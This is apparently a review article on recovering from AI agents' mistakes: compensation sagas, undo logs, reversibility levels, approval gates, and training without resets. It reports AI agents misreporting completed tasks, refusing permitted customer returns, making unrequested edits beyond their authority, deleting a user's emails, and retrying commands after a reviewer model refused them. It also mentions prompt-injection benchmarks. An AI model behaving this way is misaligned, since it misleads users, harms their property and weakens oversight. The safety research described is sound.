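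Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate either, and would probably find out from a bank statement. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by saving a checkpoint right after each payment and not restoring an earlier one. Often an earlier checkpoint wouldn't have helped anyway. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify 95 failed runs. By its classification, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, while in 56 the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. These runs involved questions and programming tasks, almost none of which changed an outside system, so the share could differ for payments. In Bob's case, though, nothing was wrong with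 the transfer, and the agent only had to repeat the receipt check.

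## Undo and compensation as safeguards

The remedies for Bob's second payment stop an agent from repeating an action, but they don't help if the first action was a mistake. To prepare for that, an operator can make sure there is a way to undo the agent's actions or compensate for them, and then let it work.

The case for these safeguards is strong. Nobody can copy a hotel's booking system for an agent to practise on, but an agent can cancel a real booking or restore an old setting. Undo also covers mistakes that nobody foresaw, whereas people can only write rules against actions they anticipate. If most mistakes are easy to reverse, an agent can try a plausible fix, look at the result and try another without waiting for a person each time.

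### Sagas

The idea comes from databases. An ordinary transaction hides its changes from everyone else until it is complete, which can slow a busy system badly if the transaction runs for a long time. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into smaller transactions that each take effect at once, and pairing each one with a second transaction that offsets it. They called the result a saga. If step $j+1$ fails, the system offsets the completed steps in reverse order:

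$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_j,\ C_j,\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1$$

A saga pairs each step $T_i$ with an offsetting step $C_i$. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. A saga would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

A restore puts a saved state back as if the later steps had never happened. A saga adds new actions to the history instead, so the hotel's records show a booking and a cancellation. Other people can also see each step as soon as it takes effect, and act on it. Suppose a shop's agent changes a price from €200 to €20 by mistake and changes it back ten minutes later. The price is €200 again, but some customers now have order confirmations for €20. Bindschaedler (2026) likewise points out in *Rebooting Microreboot* that a reversible repair to an online service can do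 harm before anyone reverses it.

### Repairing a cloud system and trying again

Undo works best where the operator controls the system and can quickly tell whether a change helped. Cloud services come close to this because their operators already monitor them constantly. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that does the work of site reliability engineers, who keep online services running. One agent detects a failure, another looks for the cause and a third attempts a repair. Automatic checks then show whether the alerts have cleared, the system is healthy and its normal workloads run. If the repair failed, an undo agent returns the system to a safe state, from which STRATUS can try again.

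The undo follows a rule called Transactional No-Regression, which means roughly that a failed repair must not leave the system worse than before. Otherwise, a second attempt has to deal with both the original fault and whatever the first attempt changed. The undo gives the agents something like the reset between tries at a benchmark task, as long as nobody outside the system has acted on the failed repair.

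STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, with several models. This result compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from undo. In AIOpsLab, agents type commands into a real, running Kubernetes cluster, which is a group of machines or containers managed together. But the cluster belongs to the testers, and no company's customers depend on it.

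Bindschaedler limits the agents more tightly. They can propose only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service, moving traffic away from it or adding capacity. Each action comes with a predefined way to retry, reverse or offset it. A small trusted program checks every proposal, carries it out, and can undo the completed steps if a later one fails. It blocks irreversible actions unless a human operator authorises them separately.

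In simulation, this reduced the rate of harm caused by agents from 77% to 4%. On a running test application, the rate was 0%, compared with 90% for agents that could use any command. Bindschaedler credits the limits on actions for these results, so most of the benefit probably came from those limits. They are therefore better evidence for giving agents only undoable actions than for repairing harm afterward.

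### Logging each call and looking up its opposite

A general-purpose agent may have dozens of tools and choose their order as it goes, so a developer can't write a recovery plan for every possible path. RAC builds the plan from what the agent actually did. A program between the agent and its tools works as follows:

1. It logs each tool call, runs it, and marks it as completed or failed.
2. After a failure, it retries the call if the error looks temporary.
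3. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for an alternative tool.
4. If that fails too, it goes through the log in reverse. For each completed call, it looks up a tool that offsets it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", and takes the inputs, such as the confirmation number, from the log.
5. It adds a report of all this to the agent's conversation and gives control back to the agent.

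The application's developer can list pairs of opposite tools, or a tool's author can name its opposite in the tool's description. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to find the opposite.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on simulated services only. One test was τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. They compared RAC with a plain LangGraph agent and with SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task and its offsetting steps in advance. A run counted as a success if the agent either finished the task or stopped without leaving side effects:

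| Area | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% |

RAC did about as well as SagaLLM by this measure. In telecom, though, RAC finished 99% of the tasks, while SagaLLM finished only 2% and mostly handed the customer to a person. RAC also used far fewer tokens on harder planning problems, including one where it used 10,000 to SagaLLM's 250,000. Perera and colleagues had to repair the published SagaLLM code before it would run, so these results compare RAC with their repaired version.

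The test closest to a real saga asks the agent to book flights for three people in sequence. The third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The plain agent failed all six runs. Three runs per model are too few for a reliable rate, but RAC is meant to handle this situation. Perera and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's worse results to hallucinations. RAC's log doesn't depend on a model, but in these tests a model chose the offsetting tools and their inputs.

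With Gemini, RAC also recorded 15 offsetting actions, apparently an average per run, when two cancellations would have been enough. The most likely explanation is that the agent started booking again whenever it got control back. A simulated airline doesn't charge for cancellations, but if a real one charged €30 for each, the user would pay €450 and have no tickets.

### What the log leaves out

If RAC can't find an offsetting tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text, which has no opposite. An agent that raised an error every time it printed something would be useless. Sending an email also has no opposite, but it does have side effects. If the agent had emailed the itinerary to a client before the car booking failed, RAC would cancel the trip, but the client would still expect a visitor.

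A safer default would distinguish read-only tools from tools that change something but have no known opposite. RAC could ignore calls to the read-only tools and list every call to the others in its report, so that the agent or the user could at least send a correction. Perera and colleagues suggest letting users decide such cases, or asking a language model whether a tool has side effects, but they haven't tried either.

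RAC also depends on mistakes being detected. It starts a rollback when a tool reports an error or a developer-written check finds a problem. A booking at the wrong hotel triggers neither, because the hotel's system did what the agent asked. STRATUS can watch for alerts after a bad repair, but a valid reservation at the wrong hotel doesn't set off an alert.

A lost reply can also leave a gap in the log, as it could with Bob's payment. A rollback that covers only completed calls would then miss a booking. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with lost replies. Each task ran twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with the confirmation removed after the action had gone through. The services were simulated, and the main test used two small open-weight models.

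The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks normally. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. A local undo log raised recovery to 43.9%, compared with 42.8% for simply retrying. The log had no list of offsetting actions and no way to query the service about what had happened, so this is not a fair test of RAC. It does show that an undo log is of little use without a way to check the service's records.

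### A hotel booking taken back

Undoing an agent's actions can leave the user worse off even when the log of those actions is complete and correct. Suppose a user has a room at the Harbour Hotel for two nights at €140 each and asks an agent to request a quieter room. The agent misreads this as a request for a quieter hotel, cancels the room at no charge, and books two nights at the Station Hotel for €160 each. The Station Hotel keeps the price of one night if a guest cancels. The agent then emails the new address to a colleague who is picking the user up. An hour later, the user notices and asks the agent to undo everything.

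| Order of undo | What the agent did | Offsetting action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Emailed the colleague | None known | An email with the wrong address |
| Second | Booked the Station Hotel for €320 | Cancel the booking | A fee of €160 |
| Third | Cancelled the Harbour Hotel | Book it again | Possibly a higher price, or no room |

If the Harbour Hotel still has a room but now charges €190 a night, the user pays €100 more for it. Together with the fee, the mistake costs

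$$160 + 2 \times (190 - 140) = 260$$

euros. A log would show both bookings as successfully compensated.

It is worse if the Harbour Hotel is full. By the time that booking fails, the harness has already cancelled the Station Hotel, so the user has paid €160 and has nowhere to sleep. A person would probably check the Harbour Hotel first and keep the Station Hotel room if nothing was available. Undoing steps in reverse order makes sense when later steps depend on earlier ones, as when a program has to delete a file before it can remove the folder. It can be the wrong order when the steps are alternatives.

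RAC always rolls back everything, so it cannot stop halfway and keep what is useful. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future work. Until then, a harness could at least look up the cancellation fee and the current room price, and show both to the user before it undoes anything.

### Saving what an undo will need

Some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. Once an agent has deleted a database, it can't restore the contents unless somebody copied them first. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds every tool that changes something in three parts. The first saves what the undo will need, such as the database's structure and rows, the second carries out the action, and the third is a script that can restore the earlier state.

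CoAgent uses these tools to let several agents work on the same system at once. It gives each agent a place in a fixed order before they start. The final result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order. Suppose agents 1 and 3 have both changed a setting when a change from agent 2 arrives late. If the order of the changes matters, CoAgent takes back agent 3's change, applies agent 2's, and then applies agent 3's again:

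$$w_1,\quad w_3,\quad w_3^{-1},\quad w_2,\quad w_3$$

Here $w_i$ is the change made by agent $i$, and $w_3^{-1}$ is the undo script for agent 3's change. If agent 3 had only read the old setting, CoAgent would notify it of the new value, and agent 3 would decide which parts of its work to correct.

CoAgent marks tools for external email and payments as unrecoverable, and doesn't run them until every agent earlier in the order has finished. This prevents agent 3 from emailing a figure that agent 2 is about to change. It doesn't prevent an email to the wrong customer, because nobody checks the message itself. The first agent in the order doesn't have to wait, and neither does an agent working alone.

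CoAgent also deletes the undo data when the agent's session is committed, meaning that the agent's changes become final. A user who later finds a mistake in the result can no longer use the scripts to undo it.

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks that they designed to conflict. Half came from WorkBench, a simulated office, and half from AIOpsLab, which they ran on a one-machine cluster on their own server. No outside service was real. With ten trials per pair, the results were:

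| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Tokens compared with one agent at a time | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | About the same | Only 13% of trials ended correctly |
| Locking shared data | 1.04 times | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Restarting after a conflict | 0.93 times | 1.83 times | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | An agent misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 trials |

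These numbers support using undo to coordinate agents, but they don't show that undo makes agents safe, because the conflicts came from timing and each agent's own plan was sound. CoAgent also assumes that every change goes through its tools. If a colleague edits the same system by hand, the framework has no record of the edit, and an undo could overwrite it.

A second experiment tested this kind of undo on a system that the operator controls. A separate agent built tools for 71 AIOpsLab tasks, starting from none. It ended up with 25 tools, of which 12 changed the cluster, and it found a working undo for all 12. Agents with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that typed its own commands. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tools themselves, which gave the agents hints about what to check, so the improvement is little evidence that undo helps.

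### How few systems offer any rollback

The June 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It covers only research on agents that keep information between sessions, and its count combines three different abilities: correcting a fact in an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Fewer than 27 of the works therefore include the last ability.

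The exact number is uncertain, because two people who independently labelled a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. But 269 works dealt with retrieving stored information, so a few labelling errors would not change the finding that rollback is much rarer. The survey also searched specifically for work on rollback, so it is less likely to have missed most of it. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded, or what resources it required, after an agent's stored state was corrupted.

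Evidence from real use is even scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that includes STRATUS, found that evidence for practices such as rollback came mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study with evidence from production for agents that do not run cloud services.

### Showing users what cannot be undone

If an undo will be incomplete, the user should know before relying on it. *Task-State Governance* describes TaskVM, an interface from October 2026 for agents that operate ordinary apps by clicking and typing. For each task, it shows what the user wants to change, what must stay the same, and what the apps currently display. For example, a user who postpones a briefing by a day can ask for a new calendar entry and announcement, and mark a flight booking as something the agent must not change.

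TaskVM labels each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. If the user asks for a rollback, a window lists the steps TaskVM would undo or offset and marks those it can't. The agent then carries out the rollback with ordinary clicks and typing, since TaskVM has no special access to the apps. A verifier that doesn't see the agent's conversation checks new screenshots, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. In the tests, though, the verifier and the agent ran on the same language model, so they could make the same mistakes.

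In an automated test, TaskVM met all the requirements in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first. TaskVM took more than twice as long as the direct agent. It restored the protected earlier state in four of the six trials that called for a restore. The other agents, which had no restore command, never restored that state in their eight trials.

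In one study, 37 people used both TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise an agent in simulated apps. The agent's behaviour was prerecorded, so both interfaces showed the same mistakes. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.6 with TaskVM and 4.6 with chat, and their trust at 5.5 with TaskVM and 4.4 with chat. Eleven people used rollback in TaskVM, 17 times in total, and two used it in the chat interface.

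However, participants' own corrections had the right result in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. They felt more in control and trusted the agent more, but they weren't better at fixing its mistakes. This could become a problem if an "undo" button encourages people to let an agent do riskier things. TaskVM reduces that danger for a completed payment by labelling it irreversible. Its label for the hotel booking, "compensable", helps less because it doesn't show whether undoing the booking will be free, cost €260 or leave the user without a room.

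## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone, and asking first

When a TaskVM user asks for a rollback and finds a step that can't be undone, the agent has already acted. An operator can sort the possible actions in advance, using similar labels, and have the harness stop for approval before the ones that are hard to undo.

*Can You Undo It?*, by Waghmare and Sufi, sets out a scheme for this called Reversibility Classes. It has five levels:

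| Level | Meaning | Example from the registry | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Read from a database | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Save a new version in Git, a version history for code | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Create a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Close a browser tab | Ask every time |
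| R4 | Irreversible | Run a command that changes database records | Never act on its own |

The software uses a simpler scheme than the table. By default, its approval gate prompts the user before R2, R3 and R4 actions, while R0 and R1 actions follow the user's existing permission settings.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for R1:

- Somebody has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The agent can put that state back with the access it already has, without another person's help.
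- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

The wrong address in the hosted database meets all three conditions if the agent saved the old one, but only until the warehouse prints a label from it. The gate has to assign a level before the call, when nobody knows what the warehouse will do.

If a tool is not in the registry and has no trusted label, the gate treats it as irreversible. This is stricter than RAC's default for tools with no known opposite. It causes unnecessary requests, but it would stop an email from being sent through a tool that nobody has rated.

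Rules can lower the level for a narrow form of a call, such as a preview of a file edit. A database command that starts with SELECT doesn't qualify automatically. It normally only reads data, but it can call functions that change data. An operator can also lower an action's level by saving the state before the action runs. If the save fails, the original level applies. Nobody can lower the level of an action that discloses information to outsiders.

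The scheme is less strict about notifications. It rates a message meant for outsiders as R4, but does not cover messages that a service sends as a by-product. Moving a meeting could therefore count as restorable even if every guest gets an email about it.

### Labels from the tools' own developers

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It rates 333 of the tools as R0, meaning they change nothing, and 115 as R4, meaning their changes are irreversible. The R4 tools are 57% of the 203 that change anything. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of calls are irreversible, because that estimate counts calls rather than tools.

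MCP already lets developers label whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, and whether it reaches beyond a closed system. The standard includes a warning against trusting labels from untrusted sources. Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels of 481 tools into their own levels and compared the results with the levels in the registry. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter, with the labels giving a higher level for 85 and a lower one for 33.

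No combination of labels corresponds to R2, because developers can't use the labels to declare that an action can be compensated, or at what cost. For a gate, though, what matters is whether it asks first. A gate that used only the labels would ask about 41 tools that the registry would let through, and would let through 20 that the registry would stop. Ten of those 20 are labeled read-only, but the registry rates them irreversible.

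The registry's own ratings may be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI help. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry's, and most of the others were higher. Agreement was good at the ends of the scale, with matches for 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools. But only one rating matched among the 31 tools listed in the registry as restorable. The default gate would let an agent use all 31 without a new request, whereas under Sufi's ratings the agent would have to ask about 30 of them.

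Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on where the tool runs, so a general registry can't settle them. The review isn't an independent check, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved AI suggestions for 139 of the ratings.

### What recorded runs can show about a gate

Waghmare and Sufi also applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. About half came from τ²-bench, and the rest came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker has planted instructions in some of the text an agent reads.

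For this test, the gate included a session guard. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any tool that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The comparison was with two simpler rules:

| Rule for asking | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
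| Reversibility levels with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The perfect score covers only the 29 runs, out of 47 in which attacks reached their goal, where Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible. The gate caught 11 more than the simple rule only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data to an attacker's site. When they counted visits as ordinary reading, the gate caught 18, the same as the simple rule.

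The levels didn't reduce interruptions. In the airline, shop and telecom runs, both rules produced 1,819 requests each, presumably because nearly every tool there that changes something is at least R2. Making certain file edits restorable by saving a copy first removed one of the 1,904 total requests. Of the 770 attack-free runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

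A replay also can't show what would have happened after the gate stopped the agent. The agent might have given up, asked a question or tried another route, but the recording continues as if the gate had not stopped it. There is also no user to approve or refuse the action. "Stopped" in the table means that the gate would have asked for approval, which a careless user might still have given.

### An undo that erases a colleague's work

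A benchmark can safely restore a snapshot because nobody else is using the environment. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a text file, a second person edited another paragraph, and the harness then restored the snapshot from before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this erased the second person's work along with the agent's.

A more careful harness restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left this file alone. Another method compared the original, the agent's version and the current file, then removed the agent's paragraph and kept the other person's. When the agent and the other person had edited the same line, it made no change and left the decision to a person.

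Undo commands that don't use snapshots had the same problem. Git's usual undo for a saved version goes back one version. When a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, the undo removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. In a database test, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also deleted the colleague's row. The database then matched its starting state, so a benchmark that compares end states would have counted this as a perfect undo.

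To undo a change to a single database row safely, the harness only had to check that the row still held the value the agent had written before restoring the old one. The tests were small and made one edit at a time, so they don't show what happens when two people write at the same moment.

Agents find this kind of selective undo difficult too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a hard test in which a coding agent has to revert its own changes after a long session without touching the user's. GPT-5.5 scored 0.52 out of 1 for reverting its work perfectly and 0.57 for preserving the user's. GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 and 0.53.

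Whether an action can be undone can also depend on software the agent doesn't control. When the testers closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich text editor did not come back in any of the three. A single reversibility level for "close tab" will therefore be wrong for some users.

### Finding the undo before allowing the call

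A level doesn't show which steps would undo an action. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that looks for those steps before it allows a call. For each area of business, a person writes a table of the tools and their opposites. The gate checks this table against the current database and scores each undo step $u$:

- An exact opposite gets $w$, the writer's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1.
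- An opposite that works only under some condition gets $w$ if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action gets $w(1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ stands for the loss, such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system gets 0.

The score of a whole undo sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

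POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. With $w = 0.9$ and $\ell = 0.1$, for example, a compensable booking scores 0.81 and goes ahead. But the table's writer sets $\ell$ in advance for each type of loss, so a €5 fee and a €160 fee could get the same score.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models, and the average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business area. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the six did worse on retail tasks. GPT-OSS-120B's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, and the gate refused its attempts to return delivered items 150 times. Customers are entitled to ask for returns, so many of these refusals were probably mistakes.

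The undo search may not explain the airline gains. When Kang and colleagues removed most of the undo routes from the table in a test with one model, the gate refused almost every change, but the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full table. This may be because an agent that changes nothing passes any task in which the right outcome is no change. Kang and colleagues also never ran the undo sequences, so the tests don't show whether they would have worked.

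Refusing to act is too strict for a shop that accepts returns. POLAR has a version that asks the customer instead, but that version's stored results conflict with those first submitted, and Kang and colleagues withheld the comparison. The best published figures on asking first come from commercial agents.

### Agents that ask before they act

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) covers an early agent that used a web browser to shop, book and manage email. OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests. It made 13 mistakes, of which eight could be reversed within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

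- an email to the wrong recipient
- two bulk removals of email labels
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food order

OpenAI then trained the model to ask before actions such as buying something or sending an email. On 607 test tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI also trained it to refuse bank transactions, and on email sites it paused whenever the user looked away from the page or became inactive. OpenAI (2025) reran the confirmation test in May with a newer model, which asked in 94% of cases overall and before every financial transaction.

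Scores have changed little since then, although the tests may differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives its Sol model 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for other confirmations. GPT-5.2 had scored 0.94 for other confirmations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, measures outcomes rather than requests. It placed agents in realistic workplace apps with unclear instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Each agent ran with and without a confirmation policy, which is a written instruction on when to ask. The table shows how often things went wrong:

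| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions. Astra without the policy did better overall than Sol with it, so using a more careful model helped more than adding the instruction to ask. For Astra, the policy mainly reduced unauthorised transactions and had no clear effect on data leaks. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so ordinary use should produce lower rates of these failures.

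In all these tests, the model decides when to ask. It can misjudge an action or lose the instruction to ask during a long session. One agent lost the instruction this way before deleting emails from its user's inbox. A gate in the harness doesn't depend on the model's memory, but it does require a way to determine what each action does. This is easy for a tool called "send email" and hard for a mouse click, where a program such as WebOperator has to guess from the button's label.

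A second model can also check actions. In Codex, a reviewer model called Auto-review can block risky commands and tell the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI tested what agents do after such a refusal. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again, while Astra never did. Gates therefore have to withstand repeated attempts, and a user who refuses a purchase shouldn't have to keep refusing it.

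### From test sites to real ones

These scores don't show how often an agent asks on real websites. OpenAI says the results in its GPT-5.5 card come from offline tests unless it states otherwise. A tester knows which button on a test site places the order, but a real site may charge the user when the agent clicks "Continue". The people who tried to break Operator's safeguards were told to avoid real harm and sometimes built mock websites, so OpenAI warned that they might have missed the worst risks.

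Another reason for doubt is that agents may overstep their authority more often in long sessions. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, on series of related tasks in which the limits of the agents' authority often changed unannounced. Moderate oversteps, such as an unrequested edit to a shared document, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the oversteps was severe, and in a separate test the agents adapted correctly all 17 times someone explicitly changed their permissions.

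Some evidence also suggests that test results carry over to real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked a method that takes real past conversations and has a model write a new last reply. For GPT-5.5, the rates of forbidden content in these simulations were close to the real rates, typically differing by a factor of about 1.2, but the comparison covered chat replies rather than purchases.

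Astra also did better than Sol by similar margins in two tests that measure different things. With the confirmation policy, Astra had about 60% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol in the workplace apps. In a simulation based on real coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, it had about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour. Neither test used live websites. The results suggest that a test can show which of two models is more careful, even if its error rates don't apply directly to real use.

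An operator could check a gate's accuracy by comparing the log of approvals with the records of the shop or email provider, which include every order and sent email. This would show how many went out without a request for approval, including those where the agent didn't realise its click was final.

### Whether people read the requests

OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. This is close to the 92% of cases in which the model asked, so the estimate seems to assume that users catch almost every mistake they are shown. If the agent asks about a share $r$ of its mistakes and the user catches a share $c$ of those, the gate prevents

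$$r \times c$$

of them. With $r = 0.92$ and a user who catches half, that is 46%. An agent that always asked would raise it only to 50%.

Mistakes are harder to catch when they are rare. The recorded runs would have produced about 157 approval requests per 100 tasks, and Operator made five serious mistakes per 100. If both rates applied to one agent, and every serious mistake led to a request, the user would see about 30 harmless requests for each one that mattered. A better agent would make fewer serious mistakes, so users would be more tempted to approve its requests without reading them.

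Sufi's review is a small example of how this can happen. Sufi gave the first nine ratings one at a time, with explanations, and only one followed an AI recommendation. Sufi then approved the other 139 in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong, because it rated a browser tool as having no effect although the tool can write a file. Sufi was one person rating tools on paper, with no money at stake, so this is weak evidence about people who approve real payments.

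In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong.

That works for a file edit but not for an email, which has usually been sent by the time the user interrupts. An operator could let the agent edit files freely and have it ask for approval only before emails, payments and bookings, showing the recipient, the amount and the cancellation terms each time. This would remove few requests in the shop and airline runs, where most changes involve orders and bookings. It would help more with coding agents, because users would no longer have to review many file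 edits alongside the occasional email.

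## What agents learn when every training episode is reset

An approval gate can stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, but the agent's training may be one reason it tried to. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and the developers adjust the model to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. The environment usually returns to a starting state afterwards, as in a benchmark, so anything the agent broke is intact when the next episode begins.

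### Three ways to free up a disk

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, write the usual goal of such training as finding the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_0 \sim p_0$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $p_0$ is the set of states from which every episode starts, whatever happened in the previous one. The sum stops at $T$, so it leaves out any harm that comes later. It also includes only what the developer put into $r$, so it leaves out even immediate harm to people whose losses are not part of $r$.

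For example, suppose an office agent has ten tasks and gets a reward of 1 for each one it finishes. The first task needs space on a full disk. The agent can delete its own temporary files, a folder of old invoices that half of the later tasks need, or a colleague's photos, which no task needs. If later rewards have full weight, the expected totals are:

| What the agent deletes | Reset after every task | No resets |
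|---|---|---|
| Its own temporary files | 10 | 10 |
| The old invoices | 10 | $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ |
| The colleague's photos | 10 | 10 |

All three choices look equally good when the environment is reset. Without resets, the agent loses 4.5 points for deleting the invoices but still loses none for deleting the photos. Removing the resets helps only if the training program traces later rewards back to the earlier deletion. If it scores each task separately, the agent does worse on the later tasks but gets no signal that the deletion was the cause.

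When careful and careless choices earn equal rewards, training leaves the agent with the habits it already had. Those may include some care, since a language model has read a great deal about people who were upset to lose their files. But even a small difference in reward can teach the agent to be careless. If the agent needs extra steps to find its temporary files and the reward deducts 0.05 for them, the careful choice earns 9.95 under resets and the other two earn 10, so training favours deleting somebody else's files.

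### Robots that learned to put things back

Robotics researchers wanted to reduce resets because a person often has to carry them out. Eysenbach and colleagues trained two policies together in simulation. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy then tries to return everything to the starting state. Before the forward policy takes an action, the program estimates how well the reset policy could recover from it. If the estimate is too low, the program cancels the action and switches to the reset policy. It triggers a "hard" reset, which on a real robot would mean calling a person, only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

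One of their tests closely resembles the disk example. On a small grid, the agent could earn the same reward at either of two goals, but it could never leave one of them. The forward policy did not favor either goal, but the reset policy kept the agent from entering the one it could not leave. On another grid, a stricter limit on risky actions reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task.

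The method also worked on larger simulated tasks. A robot arm that pushed a puck earned the same reward as it did with ordinary training and needed half as many hard resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A robot running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training and earned a higher reward, because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter for live services. The agent learns to avoid a dangerous state only after it has entered that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset. An agent that learned to use email this way would have to send some bad emails first. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

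Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark called EARL to compare such methods. It has six simulated tasks for robots. Most methods had to train for 100,000 to 400,000 steps between resets, while a comparison agent got a reset every few hundred steps. On three of the tasks, where 1 is a perfect score, the final policies did as follows:

| Training method | Move a mug | Close a door | Insert a peg |
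|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rare resets, standard method | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, with a second policy that returns to the start | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare resets, with practice starting points chosen by the program (VaPRL) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

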